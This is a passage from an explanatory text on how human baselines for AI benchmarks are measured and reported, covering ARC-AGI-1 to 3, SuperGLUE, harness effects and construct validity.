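Adversarial filtering tends to leave harder items, some of which are hard only because they are faulty. Designers can find the faulty ones by asking people to answer the remaining items. The results also provide a *human baseline*, the measured score of a described group of people under stated conditions, which readers can compare with a model's score.

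Checking that an item is sound and producing a comparison score need different evidence. An item is probably sound if a few people independently reach the labelled answer, even if most people fail it. A comparison score has to measure how well a particular group does, which depends on who takes the test, their pay and training, the time and tools they have, and how many attempts they get.

### What people's answers reveal about an item

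Suppose ten people answer a four-option question and only one picks the labelled answer. If the other nine all pick the same option, the label is probably wrong. If they split between two options, the question may be ambiguous. If they spread their answers over the other three options, they were probably guessing, because the question is too hard or leaves out information they need. The score is 10% in every case, so designers need to see the individual answers.

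Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked for faulty labels in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks. They focused on tasks where people had scored suspiciously low. One question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the labelled answer is "true". Another is what changes the motion of a moving object, with "Mass of the object" labelled right and "The object's mass" labelled wrong.

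Faulty labels can lower people's scores more than models' scores, because a careful reader loses marks on mislabelled items while a model that has learned the dataset's artefacts may not. Declerck and colleagues give examples rather than an error rate, so the size of this effect on SuperGLUE is unknown.

### Which figure to report

Imagine that five equally able people answer 100 two-option questions. Each has an 80% chance of being right on any question, and their mistakes are independent. Designers could report any of these figures as human performance:

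| Figure | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 80% |
| Best of the five people | about 85% |
| Majority vote of the five | 94% |
| Questions that at least one person got right | almost 100% |

A model that scored 90% would do better than every individual but worse than the group's vote. The share of questions that at least one of five people gets right means very little on multiple-choice tests, because with two options per question, five people guessing at random would reach 97%. It is more useful when people have to produce an answer that nobody is likely to guess.

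The human score of 94.0% on WinoGrande, the filtered pronoun benchmark, was the majority vote of three crowd workers. If the workers' mistakes were independent, each worker was right about 85% of the time. The model that reached 91.2% by 2022 would then have outscored a typical worker, despite scoring below the majority vote. Workers probably share some mistakes, which would put the typical worker closer to 94%.

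Human scores can depend on who takes the test and how much time they get. Linguists far outscored crowd workers on HANS, and people counted the legs of altered animals much more accurately when they had longer to look.

### Three human tests of the ARC benchmarks

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and draws the output for a new grid. Grids have up to 900 cells in ten colours, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

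LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of grid tasks, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026 and consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describe how people were tested on these later versions.

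| | ARC-AGI-1 (public evaluation set) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 946 online crowd workers | 407 members of the public, in person | 486 members of the public, in person |
| People per item | About 10 | 2 to 10 | About 10 |
| Pay | $10, with a possible $1 bonus | $115–150 per 90 minutes, plus $5 per solved task | $115–140 per 90 minutes, plus $5 per solved game |
| Attempts | Three | Two, for selecting tasks | One |
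| Time limit per item | None | None stated | 20 minutes, or 30 at most |
| Average success | 64.2% | 66% of attempts on test grids | 42% of plays of the public games |
| Success by anyone | At least one person solved 98.8% of tasks | At least two people solved every task | At least two people solved every game |

The averages do not show how much harder each version is, because almost everything else changed, including pay. The crowd workers took about 29 minutes on average, so they earned roughly $21 an hour, while people in the later tests earned between $77 and $100 an hour before bonuses.

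### ARC-AGI-1: paid workers and practised solvers

Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in early testing. In an earlier crowd study, participants scored 83.8% on 40 of the easier training tasks. LeGris and colleagues tested crowd workers on all 400 public evaluation tasks, and the workers scored 64.2%. After completing a tutorial and a quiz, each worker received five random tasks. They had three attempts at each task and were told only whether an answer was right or wrong. They could edit single cells, fill areas, copy grids and undo mistakes.

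Average success was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. ARC Prize (2025) gives models two attempts per task, so 60.2% is the fairer figure to compare with a model's score.

Of the 946 workers, 242 dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues estimated the effect by filling in the missing results. The average was 55.9% when they counted every task the dropouts left undone as failed, and 68.9% when they counted them all as solved. Neither extreme is realistic, but the 13-point gap shows how much uncertainty dropouts can add even to a large study.

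Workers also varied widely around the average, with 33.8% solving every task they tried and 16.7% solving none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each of five tasks, those figures would be about 11% and under 1%. Dropouts explain some of the difference, because a worker is more likely to solve all or none of two tasks than of five. Effort may explain more of it. About 9% of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, as a worker who had given up might submit.

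LeGris and colleagues say the 64.2% figure applies only to paid workers from one website at one rate of pay. As evidence of human competence, they instead cite the 98.8% of tasks that at least one person solved. The remaining five tasks may also be solvable. If each person had a 20% chance of solving a task, all ten people who tried it would fail about 11% of the time.

The choice of human baseline mattered when OpenAI announced o3 in late 2024. A preview version scored 76% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 88% with far more computing. Both scores were above the crowd workers' average and below the scores of the two early testers, although o3, the crowd workers and the testers had been given different sets of tasks.

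### ARC-AGI-2: what "two people solved it" means

For ARC-AGI-2, participants worked alone at computers in a room of up to 34 people. Chollet and colleagues tested more tasks than they needed and kept a task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, so a task could pass this rule without anyone solving all of it. In a final check, two independent testers completed every task in the three 120-task evaluation sets.

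ARC Prize reports that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. In a group of nine, two or more people can easily solve a task that most people would fail. If each person independently has a 30% chance of solving it, the probability that nobody does is 0.7⁹, or 4.0%, and the probability that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or 15.6%. The probability that two or more people solve it is therefore about 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other chances.

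| Each person's chance | At least one of nine solves it | At least two of nine solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 23% |
| 20% | 87% | 56% |
| 30% | 96% | 80% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 98% |

If a benchmark contained only tasks from the 30% row, its designers could discard the fifth that failed the rule and truthfully claim that at least two people had solved each remaining task. A typical person would still score 30% on the benchmark.

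Selection also makes the tasks that pass look easier than they are. A task that people solve 10% of the time passes the rule about once in four or five tries. When it passes, at least two of the nine people have solved it, and the observed success rate averages about 25%. Designers would have to give the selected tasks to new people to get an unbiased success rate.

The actual average human scores on ARC-AGI-2 were much higher than 30%, but they vary with the method of counting. Epoch AI gives an average of 60%. Chollet and colleagues report success on 62% of all attempts at test grids, including those from tasks they later dropped. For the tasks they kept, they report success on 66% of attempts at test grids, and 75% when they aggregate results by task.

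Those last two figures can differ because some tasks had more attempts than others. If two people try one task and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it, the average over tasks is 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts succeeded, which is 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is above all of these averages but below the 100% figure for tasks that at least two people solved.

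Chollet and colleagues also used the human results to divide the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point between the public and private sets. A model that does much better on the public set is therefore more likely to have overfitted to it than to have been given easier tasks.

An item can have faults even when people solve it or, as with SWE-bench Verified, when experts have reviewed it. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 found wrong cells in the example grids of a handful of tasks. Testers solved those tasks anyway, apparently by treating the wrong cells as noise.

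### ARC-AGI-3: comparing a panel with a player

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize ran test sessions several times a week in San Francisco and invited members of the public without regard to skill. Participants played about nine games per session, with one attempt at each. Designers kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels on that first attempt. When a game failed this test, they checked where players had got stuck, watched recordings and revised the game. Automated tests also screened out levels that random moves could solve too easily.

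The headline claim for ARC-AGI-3 is that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists individual results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. ARC Prize designed the private games to be harder, so the success rate on those is probably lower.

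Some of ARC Prize's rules tend to raise the success rates. The foundation left out sessions in which people raced through games with little effort. It also counted a play as an attempt only after more than 30 actions, so someone who gave up sooner did not count as a failure. Excluding people who are not trying is reasonable, but they can be hard to tell from people who are stuck.

Models receive a different kind of score, based on efficiency. For each level,

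score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the human baseline, measured in actions, and *a* is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the credit for beating the baseline.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because a lucky early choice could decide who finished near the top. ARC Prize says this raised scores by about half a percentage point. The median still excludes everyone who failed, so in the game that only two people solved, the baseline for the last level comes from those two players.

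A score of 100% therefore means matching the players who succeeded, on every level of every game. An ordinary visitor would not get that score. In a game with five levels, someone who completes the first four can score at most 67%. At launch, ARC Prize contrasted people's 100% with scores below 1% for the leading models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that people and models were not scored on the same scale. Comparing one person with one model would still have shown a large gap at that time, since people completed 42% of the public games they played.

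### Human baselines in language benchmarks

The ARC tests are unusually well documented. Declerck and colleagues examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE and of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because models had overtaken both. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The researchers identify five kinds of problem:

1. **Different items.** Models answered the full test set, while people usually answered a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the sample was 100 items, about 3% of the test.
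2. **Different ways of scoring people.** Most SuperGLUE baselines use a majority vote, but one averages the scores of individual people. The first version of SQuAD compared one person's answer with other people's.
3. **Uneven pay.** Rates ran from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some designers did not report one.
4. **Faulty labels.** Some items had wrong or ambiguous answers, like the one about shower gel.
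5. **Missing details.** Designers often left out how many people they tested, who those people were or what instructions they received.

The small samples alone weaken some claims of superhuman performance. People scored 89.0% on the 100 BoolQ items, which has a margin of error of about six points. The best system in the comparison scored 92.4%, so the difference could be due to chance.

These problems don't all favour the models. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers who had scored at or above the median in training could take the main test, and five of them then voted on each item. The resulting baseline is therefore probably higher than a typical worker's score, although low pay and faulty labels tend to lower it. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish superhuman performance, but also does not show that people are still better.

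They recommend that designers train and pay participants properly, and report participants' recruitment, background, pay and instructions, the number who answered each item, and the scoring method. They also ask designers to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline, as is possible with ARC-AGI-3's published plays.

In a broader audit, *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed 115 human baselines using a checklist for how to design, run and report them, which they based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. They conclude that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. The problems in SuperGLUE and SQuAD are therefore unlikely to be limited to those two old benchmarks.

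### Like-for-like conditions and the effect of the harness

A model also takes a test under particular conditions, which depend on its *harness*, the software that connects it to the benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model each frame of the game, carries out its chosen action and determines what the model can remember on the next turn.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window.

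| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the adapter adds 36 to 81 points. Effort makes a large difference without the adapter but little difference with it. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games, and many of its failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

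A comparison of two models should use the same harness for both. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI responded in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. When Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW had published this comparison too, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

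It is unclear whether the Standard or the Provider Adapter harness gives the fairer comparison with people. A person remembers why they made the last move, so the adapter is closer to human conditions in that respect. But people had no scratch pad, and a model can keep a long and exact record of a game. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness where it could run code, and Astra wrote a maze solver and other tools. The human testers had nothing similar. ARC Prize now plans to report both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores, labelled as such, so readers can at least choose the comparison they need.

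With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it plays efficiently once it understands a game. The baseline comes from people who completed each level on their first attempt, so the result is only weak evidence of how Astra compares with people who have more time or written notes.

Some harnesses contain part of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that a team at Duke University developed using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize keeps scores from such purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard because those scores partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the software.

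People and models can also be given the same task in different forms. People see ARC grids as colours, while models often receive them as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested models with both kinds of input on ConceptARC, a related set of tasks, and found that their accuracy with text was close to or above people's.

Practice is the hardest condition to match. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's correct number-to-colour mapping in its reasoning about a task, although the prompt included neither the mapping nor any mention of ARC. The model had probably seen many ARC tasks in training. Anthropic could already see the format of ARC-AGI-3 when it built Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the benchmark. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had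 on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder suggests that training on similar puzzles could explain the difference, but the results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

The human testers had not seen the games before, but they gained some practice by playing about nine of them in a session. Comparing their success on the first and last games, with the order varied between people, would show how much that practice helped.

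## Whether human-level difficulty validates a benchmark

Designers use human test results to compare people with models, but many also treat them as evidence that a benchmark measures the intended ability. The reasoning usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs as follows:

- People can solve the tasks.
- People solve them by using the intended ability.
- Solvers without that ability find the tasks hard.
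- A machine that solves the tasks therefore has the ability.

Inferring ability from a test score works fairly well for ordinary exams. A student who solves most of a set of new algebra problems can probably do algebra, because few people could do well any other way. Machines can often do well without the ability being tested, so making the same inference about a machine requires evidence that human scores do not provide.

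Human success shows that the items are solvable and that the labels are probably right, but there may be other ways to reach the same answers. People would do very well on the photographs of cows and camels described earlier, yet a rule based only on the ground gets 95% of them right.

### Students who answered without reading

People do not always use the intended ability either. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, had a section of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran a partial-input test on people by giving undergraduates the questions without the passages. The undergraduates scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard without the passages too. The researchers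 concluded that the section "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

The effect also appears on tests other than the SAT. In 2010, Coleman and colleagues gave 253 college students the Nelson-Denny Reading Test without its passages. The students answered 44% to 47% of the five-option questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. They did better on questions about science passages, which suggests that general knowledge helped.

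The SAT's test makers accepted that people can answer some reading questions without the passages, even on carefully built tests. Powers and Wilson (1993) call this reasonably well established in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a report from the Educational Testing Service. They gave 350 high-school juniors questions from a revised SAT without the passages and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the full test in trials. According to Education Week (1994), the juniors beat chance but did worse than the students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, classified more than 60% of the revised test's items as flawed.

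Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, used items from the SAT and other entrance exams to dispute Katz and colleagues' conclusion about the test. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, again citing the high correlation between scores with and without the passages.

That correlation has at least two explanations. Reading the passage may contribute little to the score, as Katz's group believed. Or students who read well may also know more words and facts, which helps them guess some answers from the questions alone, though they still need the passages to get the rest right. Both explanations predict that the same students will do well with and without the passage. The increase in correct answers when students have the passage is more informative, and the gaps of up to 21 points suggest that reading helped on at least some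 questions. But the two groups compared may have differed in ability or effort, so the 21 points are only a rough guide.

### Shortcuts that no person has

Even if everyone on a human panel used the intended ability, a machine could still use a shortcut that none of them could, because it has different experience, receives the items in a different form and can try far more possibilities.

Recall is the simplest case. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program, released by the ARC Prize Foundation, that scores 100% on all the benchmark's public games by replaying moves recorded from people, even though it cannot learn any game. Human testers cannot have memorised thousands of moves before a session, so their results do not measure how well recall would work.

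Machines can also learn from far more questions than a person would ever read, as the text-only model that outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays did. Radiologists haven't read that many questions, so their scores could not have shown that the wording gave answers away.

Some cues exist only in the version of a task that the model receives. ConceptARC is a set of 480 grid puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Models usually receive its colours as numbers from 0 to 9. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the objects by size, used their colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. People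 could not have discovered such a rule because they saw coloured squares rather than numbers. People given the numbers might use similar shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

A machine can also search through possibilities that a person would have no time to try. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Part of the benchmark was therefore not very hard for a solver that lacked the ability the tasks were meant to measure, although the benchmark's designers had tried to prevent this.

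### Easy for people and hard for machines: the case for ARC

In "On the Measure of Intelligence", the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a chess program that has played millions of games may be highly skilled without being very intelligent. A test of intelligence must therefore control for what solvers already know and how much they have practised.

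ARC is designed to control for prior knowledge by requiring only a few basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Children typically acquire these before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Each task also has its own rule, so that nobody can prepare for it by practising.

If ordinary people can solve a task without training, a machine that fails probably does not fail for lack of specialist knowledge. A large gap between people and machines then suggests that the machines lack something that people have. However, a machine that succeeds does not necessarily have the same ability as people.

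When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. In his view, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a much stronger requirement than passing any one benchmark, which is why ARC Prize keeps making new ones.

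ConceptARC shows why a high score is weaker evidence than a large gap between people and models. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it partly because ARC might have been too hard to be useful for research. People got 73% of ConceptARC's puzzles right on their first attempt. o3 got 75.6% right when it was given the puzzles as numbers and could run Python code. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that used an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's.

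Researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, which weakens the comparison with o3. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were, but 7% is probably too low.

Low scores can also understate a model's abstract reasoning. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, only 29.2% of its answers were correct, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they sometimes understood a puzzle but could not draw the answer.

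*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that ARC may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The fact that people find ARC tasks easy cannot settle this. A person who solves them can usually also plan a journey or learn a card game, but we cannot assume the same of a machine.

### Hard for people: expert examinations

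Other benchmarks consist of questions that most people cannot answer without years of study. A person who passes such an exam has probably had that training, which usually teaches other skills too. A doctor who passes a written medical exam, for example, has usually also learned to examine patients and notice when something is wrong. A machine may have learned to answer the questions without learning any of those skills.

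A task can also be hard for people because of a limitation that machines do not share. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, mainly because they lose track of the intermediate results. A pocket calculator does this instantly, but nobody takes that as evidence that the calculator is good at mathematics in general.

Examiners also design questions around human limitations. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a maths competition that students take without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The questions may be very hard for people and still not test something the model does badly.

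Expert scores help readers judge what kind of knowledge a benchmark covers and whether its answers are sound. If specialists usually agree with the labels and beginners do not, people probably need specialist knowledge to answer the questions. A machine could still have got the answers from the wording, as the chest X-ray questions showed.

### Equally hard for both

Similar average scores for people and models are poor evidence of how either group solved a benchmark's items, although designers sometimes argue that a benchmark is a fair comparison because both groups find it about equally hard. On the argument test that Niven and Kao examined, BERT's best score was within three points of the average for untrained people, even though it depended on cue words. Similar averages are still useful for measuring later progress, since neither group scores close to zero or 100%.

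Human-level difficulty would be more convincing evidence that a benchmark is valid if people and models found the same items hard. Even then, they could be using different information. Students who answered SAT reading comprehension questions without the passages found many of the same questions hard as students who had the passages. Obscure vocabulary in the options, for instance, could make a question harder for both groups.

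Designers need to explain why some items are harder than others. *Cognitive Psychology and the SAT*, a review from ETS, treats such an explanation as an additional requirement for construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is said to measure. In a reasoning benchmark, for example, problems that need more steps should usually be harder than otherwise similar problems that need fewer. If a model's errors depended mainly on the length of the answer options, its score would be hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning.

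### What a validity claim needs

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades because they cannot observe abilities such as reasoning directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers validate a test by checking a network of predictions about the ability. Scores on a reading test, for example, should correlate with scores on other reading tests, rise with teaching and fall sharply when the passages are removed. If a prediction fails, there is a flaw in the test, the theory of the ability or the experiment.

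Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden offered a simpler and stricter definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A correlation between the attribute and the results is not enough. The questioner's movements, rather than arithmetic ability, caused the horse Clever Hans's answers, so the horse's score was not a valid measure of arithmetic ability.

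The main weakness in using human scores to validate a machine benchmark is that scores can vary for different reasons among people and among models. People's scores on a test may differ mostly because some people read better than others, while models' scores differ mostly because some models have had more exposure to the test items. We could then infer very little about what the test measures in models from evidence that it is valid for people.

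Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that bear more directly on validity. The table applies them to a hypothetical school maths benchmark and adds the kind of causal check Borsboom's definition calls for.

| Evidence | What designers need to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the whole ability | Problems include fractions as well as addition |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the ability | Models rank similarly on a separate maths test |
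| Discriminant | Scores do not mainly reflect something else | Models do not fail just because of the answer format |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | High scorers make fewer errors on real invoices |
| Contamination | Models have not learned the answers in advance | Scores hold up on unpublished problems |
| Causal | Answers change when they should, and only then | Changing a price changes the total, but changing a name does not |

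These checks also need enough items and runs to distinguish real differences from chance, and none is conclusive alone. For example, two maths benchmarks could give similar results because they share an artefact, so convergent evidence is stronger when the tests come from different sources and use different formats. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 benchmarks.

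Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference articles to see what benchmark designers report, and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these articles, which date from 2018 to 2024.

| What the article included | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
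| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers had to make judgements and agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two reviewers coded. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at the selected conferences.

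Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, as an example. Its designers described it as useful for probing informal reasoning and attributed its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each skill contributes, and having the software evaluate a mathematical expression so that calculation errors do not lower the reasoning score. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but say claims about logical reasoning need more justification. Human scores would not separate these skills either, because most people who can reason through such a problem can also read it and do the sums.

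### Novel private tasks

Defenders of human-solvable benchmarks can answer some of these objections by keeping the tasks new and private. This prevents direct memorisation as long as the tasks stay private. The program that replays human moves, for example, would be useless on a private ARC-AGI-3 game.

It protects less well against practice on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the private set. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering, which shows that the model was familiar with ARC data but not that anyone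 trained it on millions of generated puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones. It also judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. These measures make preparation harder, though developers can still build their own games and train on those. The reply is strongest soon after a benchmark appears, before anyone has had time to prepare for its format.

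### When the shortcut works on every new task

A defender might also argue that the objection fails if a supposed shortcut works on every new task. A procedure that gives the right product for every pair of numbers counts as multiplication, even if it differs completely from the method taught in schools. Requiring machines to use the human method would confuse an ability with one way of exercising it.

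This reply succeeds if "every new task" covers everything in the claim, but benchmarks rarely test that much. In another ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to output the middle colour in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer with a different rule, picking the second smallest of the least common numbers. If the colours are numbered 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If they are rearranged as 5, 2, 8, the middle one is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The two rules require different abilities, and a few rearranged puzzles would show which one a model has.

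*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) looked for such differences by asking five models to use each ARC rule in several ways. For each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, a model was given the examples and had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. It did each of these in a fresh conversation.

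The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the standard tasks, and the two open models solved 72.9% and 63.4%. But the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring five successes. A solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Random variation also contributed, as GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings, so these models might have done better at higher ones.

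However, models also often contradicted rules that they had correctly written as programs. This is harder to attribute to the strict scoring and suggests that they could not reliably apply the rules they had worked out. Beger and colleagues expect people who understand a rule to be able to use it in all these ways, but they did not test whether people can. For the new tasks, they checked only that at least one of two or three team members could solve the standard version. If people also often failed to work backwards, the same failure in a model would be weak evidence that it lacked a humanlike grasp of the rule.

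Sometimes the dispute is about how to define the ability. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random settings and trains on one puzzle at a time. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and with no earlier training it could not have relied on recall or practice. On those tasks, it roughly met Chollet's definition of intelligence, which requires learning a new skill from very little experience. Many people would still hesitate to call it intelligent, because it can do nothing else. Whether its success counts as a shortcut depends on how broad an ability ARC's designers claim to measure.

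### When the route does not matter

For some uses, the right answer matters much more than how a machine finds it, and requiring a humanlike method could even be a mistake. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* accepts that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be desirable, for example when researchers want to find new patterns in protein sequences.

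This reply holds when the conditions of use resemble those of the test and users can detect serious errors. A classifier that relies partly on grass may work well for a farmer who photographs cows only on grass, but it could fail when the cows move to a sandy yard. Similarly, the network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia did worse on chest X-rays from an outside institution.

Claiming that a model is useful for a job therefore requires different evidence from claiming that it understands the subject. Someone choosing a model to process invoices could test it on recent invoices from the firms that will use it, including rare formats and mistakes, and measure the errors that matter. A good result would justify using the model for that job, but it wouldn't show that the model understands accounting. Most benchmarks resemble real work less closely than this test does. Bean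 and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

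## Whether a human-level score shows a human-like strategy

A human-level score alone does not show that a model works the way people do, because two solvers can reach the same score in different ways. People often infer a human-like strategy from the score anyway, and so expect the model to find the same items easy and make the same kinds of mistake as they do. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the errors that people and models make, the rules they state and the models' internal activations.

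### Performance and competence

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, including slips. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A benchmark score measures performance, so inferring competence from it can be a mistake. A student who can multiply may fail a test because the print is too small to read, and the horse Clever Hans passed arithmetic tests without doing any arithmetic.

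Firestone argued that a difference in scores is evidence of different abilities only if people and machines work under comparable constraints. For example, a network labels some patterns "robin" with great confidence where people see only television static. The network has to pick one of its labels, whereas people are free to say that the picture shows nothing, so their different answers are not by themselves evidence that the network's vision has nothing in common with theirs. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone put people under a similar constraint by asking them to guess which label a machine had chosen for such images. People did much better than chance.

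A person and a network can get the same score but have different weaknesses. Suppose each classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, but the person misses ten blurred ones and the network misses ten with unusual backgrounds. If the test had contained no blurred photographs and no unusual backgrounds, both would have scored 100%, and the results would not have revealed this difference.

### Counting shared errors

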